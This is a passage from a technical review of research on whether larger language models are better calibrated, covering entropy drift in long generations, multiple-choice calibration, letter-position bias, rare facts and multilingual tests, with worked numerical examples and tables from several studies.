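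They print excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B's continuations of Wikipedia articles to show what text looks like at different entropy levels. At the lowest entropies, the model lists one tropical storm after another or copies an encyclopedia entry nearly word for word. Around 2.5 nats per token, it writes plausible prose. At 5 nats and above, it produces strings of unrelated words, broken characters and scraps of computer code.

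### Why uncertainty grows with length

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* measured the entropy of each successive word generated by GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time. In both models, entropy rose as the text got longer, whereas a calibrated model's entropy would stay level. The paper also proves a limit on how far entropy can drift from log loss. That limit grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a small error at each step does not guarantee a small error later on.

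This is compatible with near-perfect calibration on human text. Imagine a model that gives a total of 0.2% too much probability to tokens that no writer would use at that point. Its next-token ECE would hardly register the excess. But over 1,000 tokens of its own writing, the chance that it picks at least one such token is 86%. From then on it has to continue a text unlike anything in its training data. (Larger models can also commit to a wrong answer and build on it, a different way for mistakes to multiply, which a later section covers.)

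Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a deliberately simple mathematical model, to work out how fast the problem should shrink with more training. The imagined language model only counts tokens. In training it sees m tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to

1 / i^α.

The exponent α describes how quickly token frequency falls with rank. The 1,000th most common token is 1,000 times rarer than the most common one when α = 1 and about 32,000 times rarer when α = 1.5, which gives the distribution a much thinner tail.

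The model generates text by drawing tokens in proportion to its counts. It carries on normally until it draws a token that appeared only once in training. It then derails, and its entropy is higher by a fixed amount from then on. If the chance of derailing is 0.1% per step and derailing adds 2 nats, the average entropy is about 0.2 nats too high after 100 steps and nearly 0.4 after 200. The error grows almost linearly at first, with a slope proportional to the chance of derailing.

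That chance is the share of the training text made up of tokens that occur exactly once. For a very large vocabulary and a long training text, classic results on sampling give its average as

constant × m^(1/α − 1).

If α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and a thousand times more text cuts the chance of derailing to a tenth. If α is 1.1, the exponent is −0.09, and the same increase only about halves it. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and the benefit of more text shrinks toward zero. With more text, the model sees the previously rare items several times, but a larger sample from a heavy-tailed distribution also contains new rare items.

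Human prose has an α close to 1. Real language models do more than count tokens, but Cao and colleagues suggest that names, facts and ideas follow a similar distribution, so some will always appear only once in the training data, even when a larger model is trained on more text.

### Entropy calibration in four model families

They then measured the error in Pythia (410 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). The models continued texts from WikiText (Wikipedia articles), WritingPrompts (stories people wrote in response to prompts on Reddit) and CodeContests (solutions to programming problems). Each model received 128 tokens of human text, along with the prompt or problem if there was one, and wrote up to 1,024 tokens at temperature 1. They used 5,000 examples from each collection.

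The entropy was well above the log loss in every family and every collection, and the gap widened as the text went on. The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from one position to the next, so the human texts were not getting harder to predict. The entropy of larger models climbed about as fast as that of smaller ones on prose, but more slowly on code.

To put a number on the effect of size, they plotted the error against the parameter count with both on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line. The slope is the exponent b in

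error = constant × parameters^b.

An exponent of zero means that size makes no difference, and a more negative one means faster improvement.

| Collection | Measured α | Exponent predicted from α | Older families (Llama 2, Pythia) | Newer families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.918 | +0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
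| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With exponents this close to zero, modest improvements require enormous increases in scale. Dividing the error by 10 requires multiplying the scale by 10^(1/|b|), where b is the exponent.

| Exponent | Growth needed to halve the error | Growth needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| −0.13 | about 200 times | about 50 million times |
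| −0.20 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| −0.33 | about 8 times | about 1,000 times |
| −0.35 | about 7 times | about 700 times |

A tenfold cut on prose by scale alone is therefore out of the question, while on code it would be expensive but conceivable.

Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models accumulate error on text at a similar rate to smaller ones. This fits the older families well but is a little too strong for the newer ones. Qwen2.5's largest model has about 147 times as many parameters as its smallest. With an exponent of −0.13, that increase cuts the error on prose roughly in half, which is a small gain for so many more parameters. With an exponent of −0.35, it cuts the error on code by more than 80%.

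### How far the theory explains the measurements

The simple model correctly predicts that calibration improves more slowly on prose than on code. But this agreement is based on three datasets, two of them prose, and the paper says that more would be needed to establish the relationship. Some of the fitted lines also have very few points, because Llama 2 comes in three sizes and Llama 3 in four.

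Another weakness is that they fitted α to the 5,000 most common tokens in each collection, whereas the theory depends on the rarest. The prediction of +0.089 for WikiText shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, and the probabilities of its tokens can't add up to 1 when α is 1 or less. It is better read as a prediction of no improvement.

The theory varies the amount of training text, m, while the experiment varies the number of parameters. Cao and colleagues connect the two by assuming that they grow in proportion, but every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text. Taken strictly, the theory therefore predicts an exponent of zero for Pythia on all three collections. That is about right for prose, but on code Pythia improved with size. The theory could still hold if a larger model retains more of what it saw only a few times, so that size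 acts like extra data, but the experiment doesn't test this.

No one knows why the newer families improve faster. Cao and colleagues speculate that the mix of training data has changed, particularly that developers have added a late stage of training on cleaner, less varied text. Such text would contain fewer rare items that can derail a model. They can't check this because the developers of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have not published their training details. Separating the effects of size, amount of data and type of data would require models trained for that purpose.

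*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) suggests that size does change the long-range statistics of generated text. It estimates how entropy grows with sequence length by counting repeated passages. The growth followed a stable pattern in human texts but shifted significantly with model size in texts from GPT models. The estimate uses only the text, not the model's probabilities, so it does not measure calibration.

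### Lowering entropy without raising the loss

Users rarely see the incoherent text that these errors produce, because most systems do not sample from the base model's unmodified probabilities. A common remedy is to lower the temperature, which shifts probability toward more likely tokens. When Cao and colleagues lowered it in steps from 1 to 0.8, entropy fell but the log loss on human text rose. The temperature that brought the error to zero was similar for models of all sizes, as one would expect if they are similarly miscalibrated. Instruction tuning also generally lowered entropy and raised log loss, and in Qwen2.5 it left the largest models with too little entropy, turning their underconfidence into overconfidence.

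Lowering the temperature is a blunt tool because it treats all unlikely tokens alike. An unusual surname and a garbled character may both have a probability of 0.1%, but the story can continue normally after the surname. The correction that Cao and colleagues proved possible, mentioned in the previous section, takes this into account. It makes the probability of each candidate token proportional to

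p(token)^(1 + a) × e^(−a × future entropy),

where the future entropy is the total uncertainty of the rest of the text if the model picks that token, and a is a strength chosen separately for each position to minimize the log loss. When a is positive, the garbled character loses far more probability than the surname.

The procedure starts at the last position, where there are no later tokens to consider, and works backward. If another model can predict future entropy accurately, the correction works, so a model can predict human text well without having high entropy. In practice the procedure takes far too much compute, since it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. For a text of 1,024 tokens and Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000, that would be more than 50 million predictors.

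## Do larger models give better-calibrated answers to multiple-choice questions?

In the best-known experiment, by Kadavath and colleagues, calibration on multiple-choice questions improved as base models grew from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The result depends heavily on how the prompt formats the question, and newer base models show little further gain when they choose between lettered options. Calibration has more room to improve with size on exam questions than on ordinary text, because exam questions are much rarer and even a 14-million-parameter model is close to calibrated on ordinary text.

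### Early results from other kinds of model

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, a Google model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on many question sets. Neither is a base model in the sense used here. The prompt listed the options with letters, but the researchers scored the full text of each option and rescaled the scores to sum to 1. Their easier tests covered subjects such as science and reading comprehension, and the harder one was the exam now known as MMLU.

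| Model | Accuracy, easier tests | ECE, easier tests | Accuracy, harder test | ECE, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion | 31% | 0.231 | 27% | 0.248 |
| T5, 11 billion | 36% | 0.206 | 27% | 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion | 77% | 0.095 | 44% | 0.222 |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | 82% | 0.067 | 48% | 0.175 |

The larger model had the lower calibration error in all four comparisons. Jiang and colleagues noted that this contradicts Guo's result for image classifiers. They suggested that the amount of data does not limit language models in the same way, so a larger one can use its capacity to model text and memorize facts.

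Even so, the T5 models were badly calibrated at both sizes. On the harder test they were barely better than guessing, yet most of their probabilities were close to 0 or 1. When asked which process has oxygen and sugar as its products, one model gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and the correct answer, "photosynthesis", a probability of 0.00. GPT-2 large, a 0.7-billion-parameter model and the only one in the study trained purely to predict the next token, was no better. It got 27% of the easier questions right and had an ECE of 0.244.

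Two years later, *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) compared small and large versions of five models, including BERT and RoBERTa. The small versions had 109 to 140 million parameters and the large ones about 340 million. The researchers fine-tuned each model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and to pick the most sensible continuation of a sentence from four options. They then tested each model on new examples from the same source and on examples from a different source, such as restaurant reviews for the sentiment task.

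When the test data came from the same source as the training data, the larger versions were slightly worse calibrated on the first two tasks but clearly better calibrated on the four-option task. They were better calibrated on data from a different source. Minderer and colleagues had found a similar pattern in image classifiers. The fine-tuned language models had made several passes over a labelled training set, which can cause overconfidence by itself. The study is therefore better evidence about fine-tuning than about how size affects a base model.

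### From 800 million to 52 billion parameters

Kadavath and colleagues used base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They left out smaller models because those performed poorly on many of the tests. Each question had lettered options.

They ran the models on every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench and on four other tests:

- MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects
- TruthfulQA, built around common misconceptions
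- QuALITY, which asks about long passages
- LogiQA, a set of logic puzzles

On BIG Bench, calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, by both ECE and RMS error. The largest model's calibration curve lay close to the diagonal. Large models were also well calibrated on the other four tests, including LogiQA, which language models find hard. Larger models can give worse answers on TruthfulQA in other formats, but this did not happen in the lettered format.

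Kadavath and colleagues chart the calibration errors but give no table of values, so the direction of the trend is clearer than its magnitude. The trend is unlikely to be sampling noise, because MMLU alone has nearly 16,000 questions and the result holds on several tests. But the larger of the four models also used more pretraining compute, so the trend could come from either model size or compute.

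Kadavath and colleagues credit the BIG Bench collaboration with showing, earlier in 2022, that calibration improves with size across a wide range of models on its own tasks. They also credit DeepMind's brief look at how well its large model Gopher was calibrated on MMLU. Kadavath and colleagues found those results promising enough to try several question formats.

### Letters and whole answers

The prompt that worked best lists all the options before the model answers and labels each with a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues call listing the options crucial, because otherwise the probability of an answer is split between its different wordings.

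Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's default format than in the lettered version, even though both formats list the options in the prompt. The default format puts the word "choice:" before each option instead of a letter, and the model has to write out the option it picks.

Scoring the full text of each option can distort the results even when the prompt lists the options. Suppose a model rates two options equally. One is a single token with a probability of 0.5. The other has three tokens, with a probability of 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for each of the next two, so its total probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The remaining 0.18 goes to other ways of finishing the phrase. After the two scores are rescaled to sum to 1, the model appears to favour the short option by 61% to 39%.

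Wording can matter even more than length. In one of Jiang and colleagues' questions, a learner driver practises for months before his test, and the task is to say what he is like. The correct option, "devoted", got a probability of 0.04, but this rose to 0.94 when the researchers reworded it as "dedicated". They then added up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option, made by translating it into German and back. In a version of UnifiedQA that they had fine-tuned further, this reduced the ECE on the harder test from 0.144 to 0.122. Wording therefore explains part of the error in whole-answer scoring, but most of the error remained.

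Using letters removes this problem but adds a step, since the model has to match each option with its letter. If small models are bad at that step, some of the improvement with size may come from handling the exam format better. Consistent with this, Nakkiran and colleagues found that on open-ended answers, the semantic calibration of base models does not depend significantly on size, and models with a billion parameters or fewer were already well calibrated. The two studies used different questions and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

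### "None of the above"

Choosing the best of the listed options does not require judging whether any of them is correct. Kadavath and colleagues tested this harder judgement by replacing the last option of each question, option (D) in MMLU, with "none of the above".

Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse, even for the 52-billion-parameter model. It gave "none of the above" too little probability, and neither 5 nor 20 solved examples in the prompt corrected this.

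If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, "none of the above" is correct on a quarter of the questions, so a calibrated model would give it an average probability of 25%. A model that gave it only 5% on average would be underconfident in that option by 20 percentage points and overconfident in the other three by a combined 20 points. The model may have learned to underrate the option from real exams, where it is often filler, but the experiment does not test for that.

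### True or false

The same team also had models label individual answers to BIG Bench questions as "(A) True" or "(B) False". For each question, they tested the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer separately. Calibration again improved with size. The largest model was very well calibrated over most of the range but overconfident near the extremes. Answers to which it assigned a very high probability of being true were false more often than that probability implied, and answers to which it assigned a very low probability were true more often than implied.

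This test is easier than it may look because exactly half of the proposed answers are correct, and many of the randomly chosen wrong ones are easy to reject. A person checking a model's work can't assume that half of its answers are correct.

Judging model-written answers is harder. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models' probabilities of "True" for such answers were poorly calibrated and mostly lay near 50%. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Larger models are better judges, but their mistakes are also harder to spot. They still did better than smaller models at judging their own answers in almost all cases.

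### Newer base models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports MMLU results for base models of two sizes from each of three recent families. In one version of the test, the model chose between four letters, and in the other it judged each of the four options separately as true or false.

| Base model | Accuracy (letters) | ECE (letters) | ECE (true/false) | Brier score (true/false) |
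|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.180 |

With lettered options, the larger model has a slightly lower calibration error in two families and a higher one in the third. These differences are probably too small to interpret. All six accuracies match whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had only 285 questions, or five from each subject. With confidences spread evenly over eight bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 on so few questions. Only the larger Gemma model's error is clearly above that. The other five models may all be well calibrated,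 with no detectable effect of size.

Another complication in the Qwen3 comparison is that the 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so it does less arithmetic per token than a conventional model with 4 billion.

The true/false results differ much more. ECE falls from 0.191 to 0.027 with size in Llama 3.1 and falls moderately in Qwen3. It doubles in Gemma 3, but the smaller Gemma's low ECE does not mean that its judgements are useful. One option in four is correct, so a model that always answered "25% likely to be true" would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The smaller Gemma's Brier score is 0.188, so its judgements are no more useful than that constant answer, and the larger Gemma is only slightly better. The smaller Llama has a worse Brier score than the constant answer and the larger one a far better score, so size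 improved both calibration and resolution in that family.

The smaller Gemma picks the right letter about half the time, even though its true/false judgements are almost useless. This supports the idea behind the "none of the above" test, that a model may be able to compare options without being able to assess a single option in isolation.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also had the base models state their confidence in each option as a percentage. These confidences were poorly calibrated at every size, with an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52. ECE fell with size in Llama and Qwen3 but rose in Gemma. A model with calibrated probabilities therefore can't necessarily report them in words.

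When models chose between answer letters, instruction tuning raised the ECE in each family by more than the difference between the two base models. The size trend was also clearer after tuning, as the larger tuned model had the lower error in all three families. A size trend measured on chat assistants may therefore not hold for base models.

### A larger benchmark that does not isolate size

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) measured the pretrained model's calibration on MMLU and found that post-training made it worse. The report covers only one large base model, with no smaller version for comparison. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, extended the test to more models and harder questions. They used MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), a multiple-choice version of the GSM8K maths problems, and a set of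 school science questions.

The usable results include five base models with 8 to 109 billion parameters, from three developers and several generations. A difference between a small and a large model could therefore come from the training data or architecture just as well as from size. Errors on the benchmark are higher for maths and graduate-level science than for MMLU, but this result combines base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. It does not show how much errors rise for base models alone, or whether they rise less for larger ones.

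The benchmark shows how hard it is to get a base model to answer with a letter. The researchers wrote four prompts, each with three solved examples, and measured the total probability the models gave to the four answer letters.

| Prompt | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions and headings | 24% | 99% |
| Plain questions and answers, no instructions | 59% | 36% |

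They used the first prompt for all models because it had the highest average across base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. It suited the base models poorly, since they put about three quarters of their probability on tokens other than the answer letters.

The usual remedy is to ignore all tokens except the answer letters and rescale the letters' probabilities to sum to 1. If a model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.12, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, they add up to 0.24, and its confidence in the first becomes 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5. Müller and colleagues found that the raw probabilities mostly reflected whether the model had understood that it should answer with a letter. Rescaling considerably improved calibration in the example they show, a Mistral base model with 24 billion parameters. If larger models follow the format better, they could appear better calibrated in an experiment that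 uses raw probabilities for that reason alone.

The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model did not have an answer letter among its 20 most likely tokens for any of the 25,316 questions, under any of the four prompts. The researchers attribute this to a failure to understand the task and excluded the model. But the same model scored 73% on MMLU in the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, so the cause is more likely the prompt or the software setup than a lack of ability.

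### Errors that cancel between subjects

An ECE for all of MMLU combines 57 subjects, so overconfidence in one can cancel out underconfidence in another. Suppose a model answers 1,000 maths questions and 1,000 history questions, all with 70% confidence, and gets 600 of the maths questions and 800 of the history questions right. Its ECE is 0.10 in each subject but zero over the whole set, because it is right on 1,400 of 2,000 questions, or 70%. If the bins stay the same, combining subjects can lower the measured error but cannot raise it.

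In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) report a model that had an ECE of 0.02 on five MMLU subjects combined but a higher ECE on each subject alone. The worst was virology, at about 0.07, which is 250% higher than the combined figure. They also tested LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta, on all 57 subjects and found that its calibration error was lower on the whole exam than on most individual subjects.

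Some of this difference comes from small samples. An MMLU subject has fewer than 300 questions on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have a noticeable ECE on each subject but almost none on the whole exam. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make the MMLU curves jagged. They report the same pattern on XNLI, a larger test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

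Their main experiment provides better evidence that the hidden errors are real. They trained a second model to predict, from 20 questions without answers, how to correct the first model's confidence on the mixture of subjects the questions came from. On XNLI, this reduced the average ECE of PaLM2-Large, a Google model, from 0.059 to 0.045, while the best single correction for all mixtures reduced it only to 0.049. The method also worked on kinds of text that were not in the second model's training data. Sampling noise can't be predicted from the questions, so at least part of the error must depend on the subject.

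ECE on a whole exam may therefore fall with model size either because larger models are better calibrated in each subject or because their errors in different subjects cancel more completely. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues requires a model to tell types of question apart. Larger models are probably better at this, which gives some reason to expect better calibration in each subject. Testing this would require measuring calibration error for each subject at several model sizes, with enough questions per subject to keep the noise smaller than the differences being measured.

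## Where do small models stay badly calibrated?

Kadavath and colleagues tested no model with fewer than 800 million parameters, but Zhu and colleagues tested models as small as 70 million and found that size affects calibration much more on facts and exam questions than on ordinary text, where it makes little difference. One likely reason small models are badly calibrated on exam questions is that they favour certain answer letters whatever the question. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer can be well calibrated on open-ended questions, which have no answer letters.

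### Eight sizes of Pythia

Zhu and colleagues gave eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the same three tasks.

| Task | What the model predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | the next token at a random position | ECE below 0.1 at every size, with little difference between smallest and largest |
| Facts | the first token of a name in Wikipedia text | accuracy and calibration both improve strongly with size |
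| MMLU, with five solved examples | the letter of the right option | accuracy barely above guessing at every size, while ECE falls with each increase in size |

The ordinary text came from held-out parts of the Pile, the dataset Pythia was trained on. An ECE of 0.1 is a loose standard because it allows an average gap of 10 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The conclusion also holds under a stricter standard, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues later measured a gap of less than 2 points for every Pythia model on web documents.

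The facts came from T-REx, a set of Wikipedia passages with the names of people, places and other things labeled. The model read each passage up to a name and predicted the name's first token. Zhu and colleagues scored only that token because a model that gets it right will probably get the rest of the name right. This test and the one on ordinary text each used 100,000 samples, so sampling noise is small.

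A model can be well calibrated on ordinary text overall but badly calibrated on names, because names make up only a small part of the text. If 5% of tokens begin a name and a model is overconfident by 0.2 on only those tokens, they add at most 0.01 to its overall ECE.

However, T-REx tests a model only where the writer went on to write a name, which the model can't know in advance, and this can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence a model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.4, and writers use the two words in exactly those proportions. The model is calibrated, but the test keeps only the cases where "Paris" follows, so the model's top token is always wrong despite its 60% confidence. If the two probabilities were reversed, the top token would always be right, at a confidence of only 60%. Larger models are probably better at predicting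 that a name is coming, which would reduce this distortion. Some of the improvement with size may therefore come from the choice of positions.

All eight Pythia models scored only slightly better than guessing on MMLU, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the models' lack of instruction tuning. But calibration error fell at every step from the smallest model to the largest. Eight values in random order would do this only once in 40,320 tries, so the trend is very unlikely to be chance. It may not come from parameters alone, because the larger models also used more training compute. Training a single model for longer had a similar effect, as the next section describes.

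### Confidence without knowledge

A model that scores at chance on multiple-choice questions can still be overconfident if it consistently gives one letter a high probability. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 on every four-option question, and the right answers are spread evenly among the letters, it is right 25% of the time and its ECE is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. A model that gives each letter 0.25 is also right 25% of the time, but its ECE is 0.

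| | 0.6 on "A" | 0.25 on every letter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 25% |
| Average confidence | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| ECE | 0.35 | 0 |
| Brier score of the top answer | 0.31 | 0.1875 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log loss over the four letters (nats) | 1.64 | 1.39 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than the first. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, so their confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score improves by 0.1225, the square of the first model's calibration error of 0.35, so the whole improvement comes from calibration.

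Spreading the probability evenly reduces the loss by 0.25 nats per question, about ten times as much as lowering confidence from 70% to 60% in the earlier example. Training might still fail to produce an improvement this large, especially in a small model, because lettered exam questions make up a tiny share of ordinary text.

The worked example explains how Pythia's ECE could fall while its accuracy stayed the same. If accuracy is about 25% at every level of confidence, and confidence is always higher than that, then

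ECE = average confidence − accuracy.

With accuracy fixed, ECE can fall only if average confidence falls. Zhu and colleagues found that the larger models' confidences covered a narrower and lower range. They suggest that larger models may be more aware of their limits, even though these models still can't solve the problems.

A weaker preference for particular letters would produce the same numbers. Telling the two explanations apart requires some questions that the models can answer. If a model's confidence reflected its limits, it would be higher on those questions than on the rest, but if the model had only lost its letter preference, its confidence would be equally low on all questions. Pythia's accuracy on MMLU was too low for this test. Müller and colleagues also warn that ECE can be deceptively low when a model's confidences cluster near its average accuracy, because they are then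 little help in judging whether any single answer is correct.

### Other model families

Zhu and colleagues repeated the size comparison on four more families. Calibration improved steadily with size in LLaMA-2 and OPT, as it did in Pythia, but LLaMA had exceptions to the trend. Calibration also improved steadily in FLAN-T5, but that model is instruction-tuned, so it isn't evidence about base models.

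The LLaMA-2 results are also weak evidence on their own, because the family has only three sizes, and three numbers in random order will descend one time in six. Zhu and colleagues say that factors other than size may influence the trend and that a firmer conclusion would require models more closely spaced in size.

### Matching answers to letters

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) show that choosing a letter is a separate skill from knowing the answer. They wrote a test that requires no knowledge. After three solved examples, the prompt states, for example, that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Every model they tested answered every question correctly when it could write the colour itself. Some did badly when they had to give the letter, so the format must have caused the failure.

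A model that can't connect letters with options has little to base its choice on except the letters and the order of the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, a 2025 test of teaching knowledge, distinguishes two kinds of preference. A model may favour a letter because that token is common in English, as "A" is, or a position in the list, such as the last option, which it has read most recently. When the researchers moved the right answer through all four positions, some models avoided "D". This result can't show whether they avoided the letter or the position, because "D" was always the last option. Keeping the order fixed and changing the labels would help to separate the two.

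Wiegreffe and colleagues mention earlier work which found that GPT-2 tends to answer "A" when the prompt has no examples, and that changing a single vector among the model's weights greatly reduced this tendency. Pretraining had not made this simple correction, perhaps because lettered exam questions are too unlike most of the training text.

A small model can still learn the skill. In tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored well above guessing on the colour test, MMLU and a sentence completion test. Its scores were averaged over different answer positions and three sets of labels (A to D, 1 to 4, and an arbitrary set of letters).

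### Are letter preferences stronger in small models?

*RBCorr* (2026) compares how often models choose each answer label on several kinds of question, and proposes a correction for their preferences for particular labels. Larger versions of a model usually spread their answers more evenly than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned versions more evenly than base ones. But on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, most models strongly favoured option 1, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had the strongest preference. On four-option questions, every model spread its answers fairly evenly.

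A model that chooses each answer letter equally often can still be badly calibrated. On four-option questions, it could be 90% confident in every answer but right only a quarter of the time. For example, the models Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied were worse calibrated on lettered questions after instruction tuning, even though tuning tends to make models choose the letters more evenly.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show the size of the effect on accuracy more clearly in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They ran eight models on MMLU four times, with the right answer always at A, then at B, then at C, then at D. The difference between a model's best and worst scores measures its preference. A model with no preference would score about the same each time, while one that always answered "A" would score 100% once and 0% three times.

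| Model | No examples | Five examples | No examples, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

*Gap between best and worst accuracy, in percentage points*

The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, stands out most when the prompt contains five examples. Its accuracy then drops by 56.9 points when the right answer moves from A to B. Examples can themselves create a preference, which a later section covers. Without examples, the 235-billion-parameter model has almost as large a gap as the smallest. This table therefore supports only the narrower claim that the smallest model is unusually sensitive, not Li and colleagues' conclusion that scale greatly reduces the problem.

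These results concern accuracy in post-trained assistants. If tuning weakens preferences for particular answer letters, as *RBCorr* reports, small base models may have stronger preferences than these figures suggest. None of these studies measured how much of a small base model's calibration error comes from its letter preference. One could test this by averaging each option's probability over all four positions and seeing how far the ECE falls.

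### Rare facts

A model can also prefer an answer because its content is familiar. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept the right answer to each multiple-choice question fixed and varied how well known the wrong ones were. When every wrong option was better known than the right one, models chose a wrong one 66% of the time. Their confidence stayed high even though their accuracy fell sharply.

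A small model has probably learned which names are common in a kind of sentence before it has learned the particular fact, which could contribute to small models' poor results on T-REx. This need not harm calibration on average, because common names are also the right answer more often, but it would harm calibration on questions about obscure people and places, where the familiar name is usually wrong. Abdallah and colleagues document this kind of error in modern language models generally, which supports the mechanism but does not show that small base models are most affected.

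### Languages with little training text

Exams translated into many languages allow a cleaner comparison because the questions stay the same while the amount of training text varies by language. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested three base models on a version of MMLU in 42 languages, with about 14,000 questions per language. They scored each candidate answer by how well the model predicted it, then rescaled the scores to sum to 1.

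| Language | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 26.8% right, ECE 0.071 | 25.6%, 0.072 | 29.2%, 0.055 |
| Bengali | 30.1%, 0.069 | 27.7%, 0.070 | 37.5%, 0.027 |
| Arabic | 32.9%, 0.055 | 30.5%, 0.060 | 45.3%, 0.025 |
| All 42 languages | 32.6%, 0.051 | 35.4%, 0.041 | 43.1%, 0.023 |

The small Gemma model has its highest calibration error in Amharic, where its accuracy is close to chance. Mistral has more than three times as many parameters but is no better calibrated in any of the three languages shown. Llama is only slightly larger than Mistral but much better calibrated in Bengali and Arabic. In this table, calibration error is more closely related to accuracy in the language than to model size. The three models come from different developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either size or accuracy.

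The errors are also small. The small Gemma model's ECE in Amharic is 0.07, a fifth of the 0.35 in the worked example, so its letter preference there cannot be nearly as strong. Instruction tuning increased calibration error far more than small size or an unfamiliar language did. After Huang and colleagues tuned the same Gemma model on one set of instructions, its ECE in Bengali rose from 0.069 to 0.373, while its accuracy rose by only 3 points.

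Other multilingual evidence comes from models with further training. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) studies models fine-tuned to give a probability for each option and finds that a little training data in other languages helps, up to a limit that depends on the base model. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) tested 12 models on facts tied to particular languages and asked them to state their confidence as a number. They were much worse calibrated on those facts than on general ones. Translating the questions into English improved calibration on both kinds of fact but improved the answers only on general ones.

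### Why small models can do well on open questions

Nakkiran and colleagues found small base models to be well calibrated on open-ended trivia and maths questions. A lack of knowledge harms calibration less on these than on multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

Most importantly, the model writes its own answer, so it doesn't have to match an answer to a letter and can't favor a particular letter. The five solved examples in the prompt also show what kind of answer to give. A model that doesn't know when a minor treaty was signed can give many different years in its 50 sampled answers. If the most common year appears in 4 of them, the model's confidence in that year is 8%, and it is calibrated if answers given with 8% confidence are right 8% of the time. On a four-option exam, its confidence in its top answer could never fall below 25% after the options' probabilities were rescaled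 to sum to 100%, and a habit of answering "A" could push it much higher.

The measure differs too, since Nakkiran and colleagues used SmoothECE, with a fixed width of 0.05, instead of bins.

Answer letters can't explain why the two studies disagree about facts, since T-REx doesn't use them either. But T-REx scores a single token in running text, where nothing indicates that a name comes next. A trivia question makes clear that an answer should follow, and grouping the samples removes the effect of wording. The studies also cover different model sizes. The smallest model in the study by Nakkiran and colleagues has 500 million parameters, seven times as many as the smallest Pythia model. Both findings could hold if calibration on facts is worst in models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

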